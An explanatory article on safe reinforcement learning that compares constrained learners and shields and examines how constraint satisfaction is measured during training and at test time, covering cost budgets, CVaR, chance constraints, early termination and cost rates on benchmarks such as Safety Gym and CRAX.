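# Measuring constraint satisfaction in safe reinforcement learning, during training and at test time

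## Constraints, shields and the two times at which safety is measured

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task by trial and error while keeping to a safety requirement, such as a limit on collisions or a written rule about what must never happen. An evaluator can check the requirement during training, when the agent tries actions that sometimes go wrong, or after training has ended. The two checks often give different results, so a reported safety figure is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which check produced it.

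### Reinforcement learning with a cost

At each step of a reinforcement learning task, the agent observes its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a new observation and a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, now usually a neural network. An episode is one run of the task from reset to end, often 1,000 steps long, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Training runs many episodes and adjusts the network to make actions that led to a high return more likely. The agent can't learn this way from actions it never takes, so it also needs exploration, which means trying actions whose results it doesn't yet know.

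A small robot drives around a flat arena. It earns reward for moving towards a goal and a bonus for reaching it, and then the goal jumps to a new place. Circular hazard zones are scattered over the floor. They are only markings, so the robot can drive through them, and a robot that learns from reward alone does. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) plots one episode in which such a robot drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals. A robot that had also learned to limit its time in hazards went around most of them and reached 31.

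The obvious remedy is to penalise the robot for every step in a hazard, but the designer then has to choose the size of the penalty. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced a benchmark of that name, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays for each collision. If trips pay well enough, the car may learn to drive recklessly because doing so is profitable. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the technical paper behind the post by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, adds that nobody can work out before training which penalty corresponds to which level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. The paper proposes that the designer instead set an acceptable amount of unsafe behaviour and let the training algorithm find the penalty that produces it.

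The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is the standard way to write this down. It adds a second signal next to the reward, the cost $c_t$. For the robot, $c_t$ is 1 on a step inside a hazard and 0 on any other step. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} c_t\Big]\le d,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the episodes that the policy produces, and $d$ is the cost budget. The sum of costs in one episode is the episodic cost. (Theoretical treatments often discount, meaning that they multiply a cost $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$ with $\gamma$ a little below 1, so that later costs count for less. The two benchmark papers above both report plain sums.)

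Ray and colleagues set $d$ to 25 for every robot and task, and Tomilin and colleagues use the same number. With 1,000-step episodes, that lets the robot spend an average of 2.5% of its time inside hazards. So a "safe" policy in this literature is usually allowed some unsafe behavior, as long as the average across episodes stays within the limit. Individual episodes can exceed it.

### Constrained learners

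One family of methods takes the CMDP as given and changes the learning algorithm. Most of its members build on PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update. The ones that matter for what follows are these:

- Plain PPO ignores the cost. It is the unconstrained reference, and shows roughly how much reward is available to an agent that doesn't care about hazards.
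- PPO-Lagrangian subtracts the cost, times a multiplier $\lambda$, from what the agent maximises. It raises $\lambda$ while episodic cost is above $d$ and lowers it when cost is below, so $\lambda$ is a fine that adjusts itself.
- PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier, from Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, also makes $\lambda$ respond to the current size of the overshoot and to its trend (PID is the proportional-integral-derivative rule of control engineering).
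- CPO, from Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, looks at each update for the best small change of policy that should still keep the cost within budget.
- FOCOPS, from Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, solves nearly the same problem over all conceivable policies, where the answer has an almost closed formula, and then fits the neural network to that answer.
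- P3O, from Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adds a penalty to PPO that is zero while the estimated cost is within budget and switches on when it isn't.

The ordinary Lagrangian update adds up past overshoot, so $\lambda$ keeps rising while the agent is over budget and is still high when the agent gets back under it. Cost and $\lambda$ then oscillate, and the agent violates the constraint during the upper half of each cost oscillation. The PID variant by Stooke and colleagues damps these oscillations by making $\lambda$ react earlier.

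CPO comes with a theorem about behaviour during training, which sounds like just what an evaluator would want. If each update is an exact solution of CPO's problem, the cost of the next policy satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\ \le\ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $J_C$ is the expected discounted cost, $\delta$ limits the size of the update, and $\epsilon$ measures how much worse than usual, in cost, the new policy's actions can be in the worst state. At a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99 the denominator multiplies everything above it by 10,000, so the theorem leaves room for a great deal of cost beyond $d$. And a real implementation only approximates the exact solution. When Ray and colleagues ran CPO on their 18 constrained tasks, it missed the budget on virtually all of them. Its final overshoot averaged 59% of plain PPO's, against less than 3% for PPO-Lagrangian. They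 used three seeds per task (a seed is one independent training run) and tuned the settings by hand, so the exact figures deserve some slack, but the gap is wide.

All of these constrained learners get their information about cost from experience. In their usual form, the robot starts with no information that hazards are bad or about how its motors could carry it into one, and it learns both by driving into them.

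### Shields

The other family puts a separate component, called a shield, next to the learner. The shield checks actions against a specification, which is a safety requirement written in a formal language so that a program can decide whether a given run obeys it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), presented at the AAAI conference in 2018, brought the idea into reinforcement learning and described two places to put the shield. A preemptive shield masks unsafe actions by giving the agent a list of the currently safe ones before it chooses. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent has chosen and, if it is unsafe, replaces it with a safe one.

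The shield needs a model of how the environment can behave in order to identify unsafe actions. The model can be coarse and omit details irrelevant to safety, such as the location of the robot's goal. The construction treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the most damaging move. It starts with the states that violate the specification, then repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force a violation whatever the agent does, until no more can be added. The agent can stay safe indefinitely from any remaining state, and the shield permits only actions that keep the agent in those states.

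A worked example from Alshiekh and colleagues shows why looking ahead matters. A water tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow. Its inlet valve, once open, has to stay open for three seconds, and up to 2 litres can flow in per second while nothing flows out. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The tank isn't overflowing at 94 litres, but opening the valve then could fill it to 100 before the valve is allowed to close. A shield for the driving robot would similarly have to account for momentum and brake some distance before the edge of a hazard.

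So a shield can prevent the first violation, which a constrained learner can't guarantee, but it needs a model. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) stress in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a shield's guarantee is always relative to its model, so the shield can't protect against a safety-relevant factor that the model omits. They also describe shields that tolerate a small probability of violation, for environments where no action is entirely safe.

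The two families also start from different requirements. A CMDP with $d=25$ allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, while the specification "never enter a hazard" allows none.

### The benchmarks

The driving robot comes from Safety Gym, a 2019 benchmark by Ray and colleagues. Its three robots are Point, which turns and moves on a plane; Car, which has two-wheel drive; and Doggo, which has four legs. The three tasks are reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box. Each combination of robot and task has two constrained versions, one with some unsafe elements and one with many, which makes 18 constrained environments. The robots sense their surroundings through a simulated lidar. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe route.

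*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym after its underlying software stopped receiving updates, and added robots, tasks with speed limits, camera-only input, settings with several agents and a library of 16 algorithms. CRAX (Tomilin and colleagues, 2026) runs the whole training loop on a graphics processor. Its eight tasks, each with three levels of difficulty, include one where a humanoid has to crouch under a low ceiling and one where a six-legged robot has to walk with some of its feet off the ground. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full set of experiments, which took two weeks on one processor, would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium. Several CRAX tasks keep the older names but have denser hazards, so their scores can't be compared with published Safety-Gymnasium scores.

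Atari games have no cost signal, so researchers who use them to measure safety have to write the rules themselves. Alshiekh and colleagues wrote two for *Seaquest*, in which the player steers a submarine. The submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, and it must not surface with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers aboard. The shielded agent never broke either rule, and it learned the game as well as an unshielded one. But the agent saw only the screen, while the shield read depth, oxygen and divers directly from the simulator's internal state, which wouldn't be available on a real submarine.

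These benchmarks are called high-dimensional because it takes many numbers to describe a single moment. CRAX's version of the Point robot observes 62 numbers at each step. Its humanoid observes 376 and sets 17 motor commands. A small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288. Most of these quantities are continuous, but even sorting each of the Point robot's 62 readings into ten bins would give $10^{62}$ possible observations. Linear programming finds the best constrained policy exactly for small problems with a known model, but it is infeasible at this scale. Shields are also limited by size. Könighofer and colleagues put the state of the art at models with billions of states, so a shield for a task this large has to use a much smaller abstraction of it.

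### Why training and test need separate measurements

A training-time metric uses what happened while the agent was learning. A test-time metric uses fresh episodes with the finished policy, frozen so that it no longer changes. Training produces a whole sequence of policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$, of which only the last one goes into use. The CMDP as written above constrains a single policy, and evaluators normally apply it to $\pi_k$. Stooke and colleagues wrote down the stricter problem:

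$$\max\ J(\pi_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_m)\le d\ \text{ for every } m\in\{0,1,\dots,k\},$$

with $J$ the expected return. This asks the robot to be within budget on its first day as well as its last.

A learner that starts from nothing can hardly satisfy constraints throughout training. Its initial policy is roughly random, so whether it stays within budget depends on luck and how crowded the arena is. Ray and colleagues point out that standard algorithms which neither learn a model nor store past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. Avoiding the very first mistake requires outside knowledge, such as a shield's model.

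How much mistakes in training matter depends on where they happen. A thousand collisions in a simulator use up only some computing time, so someone who trains there and deploys a frozen policy can reasonably care only about safety at test time. Achiam and colleagues, however, describe a robot arm that learns to assemble a product in a working factory. Early in training it may damage itself or the plant, or hurt someone nearby, and a final policy with no violations does not undo that harm. Ray and colleagues expected such cases to become more common, because human behaviour and other complex systems are hard to simulate. They therefore asked for both the cost of the final policy and a cost rate averaged over all of training. Their benchmark and all the others discussed here are simulators, so the training violations in this literature are only a proxy for real harm.

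The two measurements can differ in either direction. On CRAX's easiest speed-limit task for the humanoid, Tomilin and colleagues compared four constrained learners throughout training, and all four finished within budget. Three had exceeded the budget earlier in training, which a table of final costs would not show. P3O's overshoot, averaged over the whole of training, was larger than the budget. The fourth learner, FOCOPS, never exceeded the budget but barely learned the task.

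A shielded agent can complete training without a violation because the shield caught every unsafe action, so its training record is little evidence of how safe the policy would be alone. Alshiekh and colleagues considered two ways of teaching an agent whose action the shield has replaced. One penalizes the action the agent originally chose, which discourages unsafe choices but doesn't guarantee that they disappear from the final policy. The other credits that action with the reward the safe substitute earned, which gives the agent no incentive to stop choosing it. They concluded that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases. A test-time figure for a shielded agent therefore describes the policy and the shield together, unless the evaluator switched the shield off.

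## Deciding what counts as satisfying the constraint

To judge costs from either training or a frozen policy, an evaluator needs a budget $d$ and a rule for deciding whether the costs meet it. A budget of 25 could limit the average cost over all episodes, the average over the worst few, the cost of nearly every episode, or the cost of every episode. The same policy can pass some of these tests and fail others. Someone who picks the test after seeing the costs can often find one that a favoured policy passes, so evaluators have to choose the test before measuring the costs.

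### Forms of constraint

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven forms of constraint from the literature. Some limit the total cost of an episode, $C=\sum_t c_t$, while others limit the cost at each step, and the limit may apply to an average or a probability.

The most common form is the CMDP's limit on expected episodic cost:

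$$\mathbb{E}[C]\le d.$$

When the constraint is a limit on expected cost, cost has the same mathematical structure as reward, so a learner can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward. This explains much of the popularity of such limits. But *SteinGate* (2026), a paper on constraints for rare but costly episodes, warns that a policy can meet such a limit by offsetting a few catastrophic runs with many safe ones.

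A chance constraint limits how often an episode goes over budget:

$$\Pr(C>d)\le\delta,$$

where $\delta$ might be 0.05. The joint chance constraint, which Wachi and colleagues include among their seven, instead limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step at all. Both kinds count bad episodes and ignore how bad they are, so an episode that costs 26 weighs as much as one that costs 900.

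Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, takes the size into account. It is the mean cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_C^{-1}(u)\,du\ \le\ d,$$

where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of episodes stay at or below. The estimate is simpler than the formula. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, run 100 episodes, sort them by cost and average the ten highest, which gives $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$. (Some authors write 0.9 for the same quantity, so it is worth checking which end a paper counts from.) If CVaR is within $d$, then the mean is too, and at most a share $\alpha$ of episodes can be over budget.

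Per-step constraints apply a limit at every moment. One version requires $\mathbb{E}[c(s_t,a_t)]\le\xi_t$ at each step $t$, where $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ the action and $\xi_t$ the limit for that step. This still averages across episodes. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, use a stricter one. They call a state unsafe if its cost exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and they add up only the excess, over all episodes $k$ and steps $t$:

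$$\sum_{k}\sum_{t}\max\{c(s_t^k)-\tau,\ 0\}.$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1, and a ten-step episode has one step of cost 1 and nine of cost 0. The average cost per step is 0.1, so the episode satisfies a limit of 0.1 on the average. The sum above is 0.9, because the step of cost 1 exceeds $\tau$ by 0.9 and the nine steps of cost 0 don't offset it.

Almost-sure constraints ("almost surely" is the mathematical term for "with probability 1") allow no exceptions. They can cover the total or each step:

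$$\Pr(C\le d)=1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \Pr(c_t\le\xi)=1\ \text{ for every } t.$$

"Never enter a hazard" is the per-step version with $\xi=0$. One bad test episode refutes an almost-sure constraint, and no finite number of good ones proves it. The requirement may also be unattainable. Xiong and colleagues note that a policy which never reaches an unsafe state exists only if the starting state leaves some way of avoiding them all. An evaluator who demands zero violations should therefore check that the random layouts don't sometimes start the robot where it can't help entering a hazard. (Rules about the order of events don't reduce to a sum of costs, and need a specification language instead.)

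A constraint on total cost can be restated as a constraint on each step. Wachi and colleagues show that an evaluator can track the remaining budget through an episode. The episode stays within $d$ exactly when no step costs more than what is left. By logging the remaining budget, the evaluator can therefore also identify the step at which an episode broke the limit.

Wachi and colleagues found that widely used open-source libraries mostly contain algorithms for two types of constraint, a limit on expected total cost and a limit that total cost must almost surely stay within. An evaluator who cares about the worst tenth of episodes, or about single steps, will therefore often test a policy against a constraint it wasn't trained to satisfy. This is a fair test of whether the policy is fit for use, but a failure doesn't show that the algorithm failed to satisfy the constraint it was designed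 for.

The probability in a safety guarantee may apply to training runs rather than episodes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a theorem that holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$, which is 95% when $\delta=0.025$. This probability concerns the randomness of the learning process, so in at least 95% of training runs, every policy the algorithm chooses to execute has an *expected* cost within budget. Individual episodes may still go over, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that 95% of episodes stay within budget.

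### Two policies that pass on average

Suppose two policies are each tested for 100 episodes with a cost budget of 25. Policy A has no cost in 95 episodes and a cost of 400 in the other 5. Policy B has a cost of 24 in every episode.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean episodic cost | 20 | 24 |
| Episodes over budget | 5% | 0% |
| Episodes with any violation | 5% | 100% |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 400 | 24 |
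| Mean of the worst 10% | 200 | 24 |

Both policies meet a limit on mean cost, and A looks slightly safer by that measure. Only B meets the limit on CVaR, and only A meets a rule that at most 10% of episodes may contain any violation. If an unsafe step means some wear on a bumper, B is better because its cost is steady and never exceeds what the designer allowed. If any unsafe step could injure someone, A is better because 95 of 100 episodes have no unsafe steps, while B puts someone at risk in every episode. Choosing between them therefore requires deciding what kind of harm the cost represents.

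Deciding what counts as satisfying the constraint includes choosing $\alpha$, the share of worst episodes that CVaR averages over. The worst 5% of A's episodes average 16 times the budget, and the worst 10% average 8 times. A would pass a CVaR test only if $\alpha$ were at least 80%, which is too large a share to call the worst episodes.

Trained policies can meet a cost budget on average and still far exceed it in their worst episodes. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard constrained learners on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, in nine combinations of learner and task. In all nine, the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes exceeded the budget of 25. For CPO on the easier goal task, the mean cost was 19 overall and 139 in the worst tenth. They also built OQ-SAC, a learner that penalises predicted tail cost. On the easier box-pushing task, its mean cost was 20 overall and 204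 in the worst tenth. Both policies also performed their tasks poorly. CPO's return was 2.9, compared with about 25 for three other learners, and OQ-SAC's was about zero. On speed-limit tasks for walking and running robots, the gap between the overall mean and the worst tenth was much smaller, and OQ-SAC kept the worst tenth within budget on every seed for three of the four robots.

OQ-SAC was trained against tail cost, and it may have failed the tail test so badly partly because the two tails are different quantities. Its training penalises the worst quarter of *predicted, discounted* cost from the current state onwards, while the test takes the worst tenth of *actual, undiscounted* cost over whole episodes. Tetteh and Fleming warn that such training and evaluation quantities are related but not interchangeable. They also suspect that the tasks contributed to the failure, since episodes that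 were both safe and high in reward were rare or absent in navigation.

Even a constraint on mean cost needs a rule for results close to the budget. A Lagrangian learner's cost tends to settle at the budget, so small random differences can decide whether its final mean is above or below it. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its mean cost is below 25. On the easiest version of CRAX's goal task, FOCOPS earned a reward of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1 and counts as unsafe, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9 and has the best score among the safe methods. With a tolerance of half a unit, fixed in advance, FOCOPS would also have counted as safe and ranked above PPO-Lagrangian.

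### From steps to episodes

Papers sometimes report safety per step, and small per-step numbers can sound better than they are. If each step has a probability $p$ of being unsafe, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one violation in $T$ steps is

$$1-(1-p)^T.$$

If each step is unsafe with independent probability $p=0.001$, the probability of at least one unsafe step in an episode of $T=1{,}000$ steps is $1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63$. A policy that is safe on 99.9% of steps would therefore violate the constraint in about 63% of episodes. To reduce that to 5%, $p$ would have to be about 0.00005, or one unsafe step in 20,000.

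Independence is a strong assumption for a robot, though, because a robot that drives into a hazard usually stays there for a while. If unsafe steps come in runs of 20, the same 0.1% rate produces one run every 20 episodes, so about 5% of episodes contain a violation. A 0.1% per-step rate is compatible with violations in anywhere from 0.1% of episodes, if one episode in a thousand is unsafe from start to end, to 100%, if every episode has one unsafe step. If policy A's costs are one per unsafe step, 2% of its steps are unsafe, and the formula would predict a violation in practically every episode, when in fact only 5% contain one. An evaluator who has the episodes should count those with violations and use the formula only when just a per-step rate is available.

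One bound does hold without independence. Wachi and colleagues use it to relate chance constraints to expected costs:

$$\Pr(\text{any unsafe step})\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

If each violation has a cost of 1, the probability that an episode contains a violation is at most the expected total cost per episode, because the probability of at least one of several events can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. A designer can therefore enforce a 5% limit on episodes with violations by setting a cost budget of 0.05. At a budget of 25 the bound is useless, because a probability can never exceed 1.

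### What goes into the cost

All of these tests take the cost signal as given, but its design also affects whether a policy passes. Safety Gym's default is the binary cost used so far, which is easy to count but doesn't distinguish a robot that clips the edge of a hazard from one that stops in the middle. Several CRAX tasks use graded costs instead. In the goal task, the cost inside a round hazard rises from 0 at the edge to a maximum at the centre. When the humanoid has to crouch, the cost grows with its height above the limit. When the two-legged walker follows a path with hazards scattered along it, the cost grows with the square of how far a foot is inside a hazard.

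The number of steps a robot can spend in a hazard on a budget of 25 depends on how cost is defined. Suppose a robot crosses a hazard through the middle at constant speed, with a maximum cost of 1 per step. Its average cost per step is 1 if the cost is binary, 1/2 if it rises linearly towards the centre, and 1/3 if it rises quadratically, so the budget allows 25, 50 or 75 steps of crossing. In the Safety Gym tasks, a budget of 25 allows 2.5% of an episode, but that figure holds only for binary costs and 1,000-step episodes. CRAX uses a budget of 25 for all its tasks, although their episodes last from 200 to 2,000 steps. With a binary cost of 1, that would allow 12.5% of the shortest episodes and 1.25% of the longest.

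Summing the costs also loses information. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that a sum treats a few severe events like many mild ones. They compare two paths with similar total cost, one with at most three consecutive unsafe steps and the other with eight, and argue that the longer unsafe stretch is worse. They propose a severity measure for use during training.

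Most tasks also contain several kinds of danger. In the button-pressing task, the robot must avoid hazard zones, moving objects called gremlins, and the wrong buttons. Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind, but Ray and colleagues combined them into one constraint for their experiments, with a cost of 1 on any unsafe step. According to Tetteh and Fleming, Safety-Gymnasium adds the costs, so a robot that does two forbidden things at once incurs a cost of 2. The same behaviour can therefore have a different episodic cost in the two benchmarks. With a single budget, a policy could also incur all 25 units of cost from collisions with gremlins and still pass, even if the designer was mostly worried about collisions. The CMDP framework allows a separate budget $d_i$ for each kind of cost, and where an experiment has only one budget, an evaluator can at least log the kinds separately.

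Discounting causes a less obvious mismatch. Tomilin and colleagues define their constraint on discounted cost, with $\gamma=0.99$, but compare undiscounted episodic cost with the limit of 25. A robot that avoids hazards for 500 steps and then spends the remaining 500 inside one has an undiscounted cost of 500. Its discounted cost from the start is only about 0.65, because a cost 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. Even a robot that spends every step in a hazard has a discounted cost of only about 100. Their formal definition partly addresses this by requiring the limit to hold from every state, not only the first, but a robot that steadily spends 25% of its time in hazards would still satisfy it.

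In practice, Tomilin and colleagues update multipliers and penalties against a per-step limit of $d$ divided by the episode length, which matches the undiscounted sum. The choice of discount strongly affects PPO-Sauté, a learner that adds the remaining budget to what the agent observes and has its own discount for that budget. On the easiest goal task, it finished with a cost of 93.6 and a reward of 34.6 at a discount of 0.99. At 0.999, the cost was 0.2 and the reward was slightly negative. Changing the discount, which a summary table would probably omit, turned a fail into a pass, but the passing policy no longer did the task.

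### Episodes that end early

Episodic cost can also be low because the episode is short. If a fall ends the episode, a running robot that breaks the speed limit on half its steps and falls over after 40 steps has a cost of 20 and passes. A robot that runs for the full 1,000 steps and breaks the limit on 3% of them has a cost of 30 and fails. In CRAX, a fall ends the episode for every robot that can lose its balance. The hazard path adds a cost for falling, which offsets some of the advantage of ending early.

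Eckel and colleagues found a case of this in Safety-Gymnasium's speed-limit task for a one-legged hopper. During the first third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian (a close relative of PPO-Lagrangian) had a lower episodic cost than SAC-LB, a learner that uses a barrier function instead of the multiplier. But TRPO-Lagrangian's episodes were also much shorter, and they describe the episodic costs of such short episodes as "deceptively low". When they corrected for length, using a measure based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, SAC-LB ranked as safer.

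Some training methods, such as the one in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021), end an episode as soon as the agent violates the constraint. Sun, Xu and colleagues reason that an ideal policy never violates the constraint, so the agent needn't learn what to do afterwards, and that shorter episodes make learning faster. This is reasonable for training, but it distorts evaluation if the rule stays on, because the rule caps the cost. For example, if a rule stops each episode as soon as 25 unsafe steps have occurred, no episode can cost more than 25, so meeting a budget of 25 is little evidence of how the agent would behave if the episode continued. Evaluators may well encounter such agents, because the *OmniSafe* software library (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) includes early-terminated versions of PPO and TRPO.

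An evaluator can easily fix this by switching off any stopping rule that depends on cost, and reporting the average episode length and the cost per step alongside the episodic cost. In the example, the falling robot is unsafe on 50% of its steps and the other robot on 3%, so cost per step ranks them correctly.

### Whether the budget binds

A constraint binds if an agent trained without it would violate it. If the constraint doesn't bind, satisfying it is no evidence that the safety method works. To check directly whether it binds, one can train an ordinary learner that ignores cost and see whether it exceeds the cost limit. Ray and colleagues included unconstrained learners in their benchmark to show that doing the task well did not automatically produce safe behaviour.

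Two CRAX tasks fail this check at their easiest level. Plain PPO finished with a mean cost of 20.2 on the humanoid crouching task and 15.0 on the walker hazard path, both within the budget of 25. No learner in the training-time comparison by Tomilin and colleagues ever exceeded the budget on either task, so the methods differed only in reward. On the crouching task, PPO had the highest reward of all the "safe" methods, 5,230 against 2,793 for PPO-Lagrangian. In a table that counts safe results, every constrained learner would get two passes on tasks where plain PPO also stayed within budget.

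But one unconstrained learner may not be enough to check whether a budget binds. Tomilin and colleagues also trained SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that learns from stored experience, without any constraint, and it went over budget on the same crouching task where PPO had stayed within it. The result depends partly on which behaviours the learner discovers, so a weak learner can make a dangerous task look harmless. It helps to try more than one learner and to confirm that each has learned the task.

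An evaluator who finds that a budget doesn't bind can make the task harder or the budget smaller. On CRAX's crouching task, moving up one level is enough, because plain PPO's cost there is 52.1. On the hazard path, PPO is still within budget at the second level, with a cost of 21.8, and exceeds it only at the third, with a cost of 36.7. At the easiest level of the hazard path, any budget below 15 would bind for PPO.

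## Measuring violations during training

A training run of 10 million steps with 1,000-step episodes produces 10,000 episodic costs. Plotted in order, these costs form a curve. In early papers on constrained learning, researchers mostly compared cost curves by eye and, according to Ray and colleagues, preferred whichever method seemed to have fewer or smaller spikes above the budget. That is hard to do consistently across many methods and tasks, so researchers now reduce each curve to one or two numbers. This loses information, so two runs with very different curves can get the same score.

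Two hypothetical runs each last 10 million steps, with 1,000-step episodes and a budget of $d=25$. In Run 1, the cost per episode is 100 for the first fifth of training and 5 afterwards. In Run 2, it is 24 throughout.

### Which experience to count

Ray and colleagues recommend that a training-time metric cover everything the agent actually did while learning. The alternative is to pause training at intervals and run separate test episodes, but these can look safer than training itself. A learner adds randomness to its actions in order to explore, and test episodes often leave the randomness out. Some learners also begin by acting entirely at random. In the experiments by Eckel and colleagues, the learners based on SAC took 50,000 random steps at the start of each 10-million-step run on Safety-Gymnasium. A robot can drive into a hazard on any of those steps, and periodic test episodes would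 miss it. (Their effect on an average is limited, though. If all 50,000 were unsafe, they would add 0.005 to the average cost per step.)

The log should contain the raw costs from the environment, because the learner's cost estimates can be badly wrong. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) traces such errors to the mismatch between discounted and undiscounted cost. In a simple test where cost depended only on the agent's position along a line, the error in the predicted change in cost was sometimes larger than the change itself.

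An evaluator who logs the cost, length and longest unbroken run of unsafe steps for each training episode, in order, can compute every metric below except those defined on single steps.

### Cost rate

The cost rate is the sum of all costs in training divided by the number of training steps:

$$\rho_c=\frac{\sum_k C_k}{\sum_k T_k},$$

where $C_k$ is the cost of episode $k$ and $T_k$ its length. Run 1 has 2,000 episodes that cost 100 and 8,000 that cost 5, which makes 240,000. Run 2 has 10,000 episodes that cost 24, which also makes 240,000. Both therefore have a cost rate of 0.024.

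Some earlier papers counted how many times the agent entered an undesired state during training. Ray and colleagues endorse that approach. With binary costs, the cost rate is the number of unsafe steps divided by the length of training. They divide because the result is easier to interpret and allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, but they concede that a much longer run can average away bad behaviour at the start. If run 1 continued for another 10 million steps at a cost of 5 per episode, its cost rate would fall from 0.024 to 0.0145 even though it had added 50,000 unsafe steps. Comparing runs at equal numbers of steps avoids this, as does reporting the total alongside the rate.

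The more debatable choice is to count every cost, including costs within the budget. Ray and colleagues argue that equal sums of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk. For example, neither run 2 nor a run with a cost of 5 in every episode ever exceeds the budget. A metric that counts only the excess is therefore zero for both, although run 2 has nearly five times as many unsafe steps.

This argument is in some tension with another in the same paper. Ray and colleagues prefer constraints to an open-ended trade-off between reward and safety partly because safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. If the budget marks that point, as it is supposed to, costs below it shouldn't count against a run. Which argument applies depends on what the cost represents. A motor that can shed a certain amount of heat per hour suffers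 no damage below that amount, so only the excess matters. If each unit of cost is a collision with a person, every unit matters, and the budget is only the amount the designer will tolerate.

The cost rate also gives a quick check against the budget. If $\bar T$ is the mean length of the training episodes, then

$$\rho_c\,\bar T\le d$$

says that the average training episode was within budget, because the left-hand side is total cost divided by the number of episodes. With 1,000-step episodes and $d=25$, the threshold is a cost rate of 0.025, and both runs pass. Like episodic cost, the check is easy to pass if episodes end early, but early endings don't lower the cost rate itself.

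To compare methods, Ray and colleagues divide each method's cost rate by plain PPO's on the same task. Averaged over their 18 tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had 24.5% of PPO's cost rate, TRPO-Lagrangian 26.5%, and CPO 64.6%. They rank any agent whose final policy meets the budget above any agent whose final policy doesn't. Between two agents that meet it after equally long training, one ranks higher if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is at least as good on the other measure. Runs 1 and 2 tie on safety, so the run with the higher return ranks higher.

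Ray and colleagues also acknowledge that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady run, even though they consider the steady run clearly preferable.

### Why safe episodes should not cancel unsafe ones

The budget check can be rewritten as a sum over episodes:

$$\sum_k (C_k-d)\le 0.$$

This sum is the signed violation. An episode that costs 100 adds 75 to it, and an episode that costs 5 subtracts 20. In run 1, the 2,000 bad episodes add 150,000 and the 8,000 good ones subtract 160,000, which leaves −10,000. Run 2 subtracts 1 in each of 10,000 episodes and also ends at −10,000. The alternative is to add up only the positive parts,

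$$\sum_k \max\{C_k-d,\ 0\},$$

which gives 150,000 for run 1 and 0 for run 2.

The distinction comes up in the theory of regret. Regret is the total reward a learner misses during training by not using the best safe policy from the start. Theorists try to prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so that the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero, and they prove similar bounds for violations. Xiong and colleagues list several earlier papers on constrained decision processes whose violation bounds apply to the signed sum, calculated from expected rather than actual costs.

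A bound on the signed violation can hold for a learner that never becomes safe. Suppose an agent alternates between a policy with a cost of 50 per episode and one with a cost of 0. With a budget of $d=25$, its signed violation returns to zero after every second episode. But half of its episodes have twice the allowed cost, and the sum of positive parts grows by 25 every two episodes. Similar behavior is plausible in practice because the cost of a Lagrangian learner tends to oscillate around the budget. If the swings above and below the budget are about equal, the signed violation stays near zero while the agent keeps violating the constraint.

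Xiong and colleagues therefore add up the positive parts at every step. They prove that for their algorithm, SUCBVI, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of training steps. Four times as much training produces about twice as much violation, so the average violation per step halves. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this growth in general. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least some fixed margin, the agent can tell safe and unsafe states apart more easily, and the bound on total violation no longer depends on the length of training (up to logarithmic factors).

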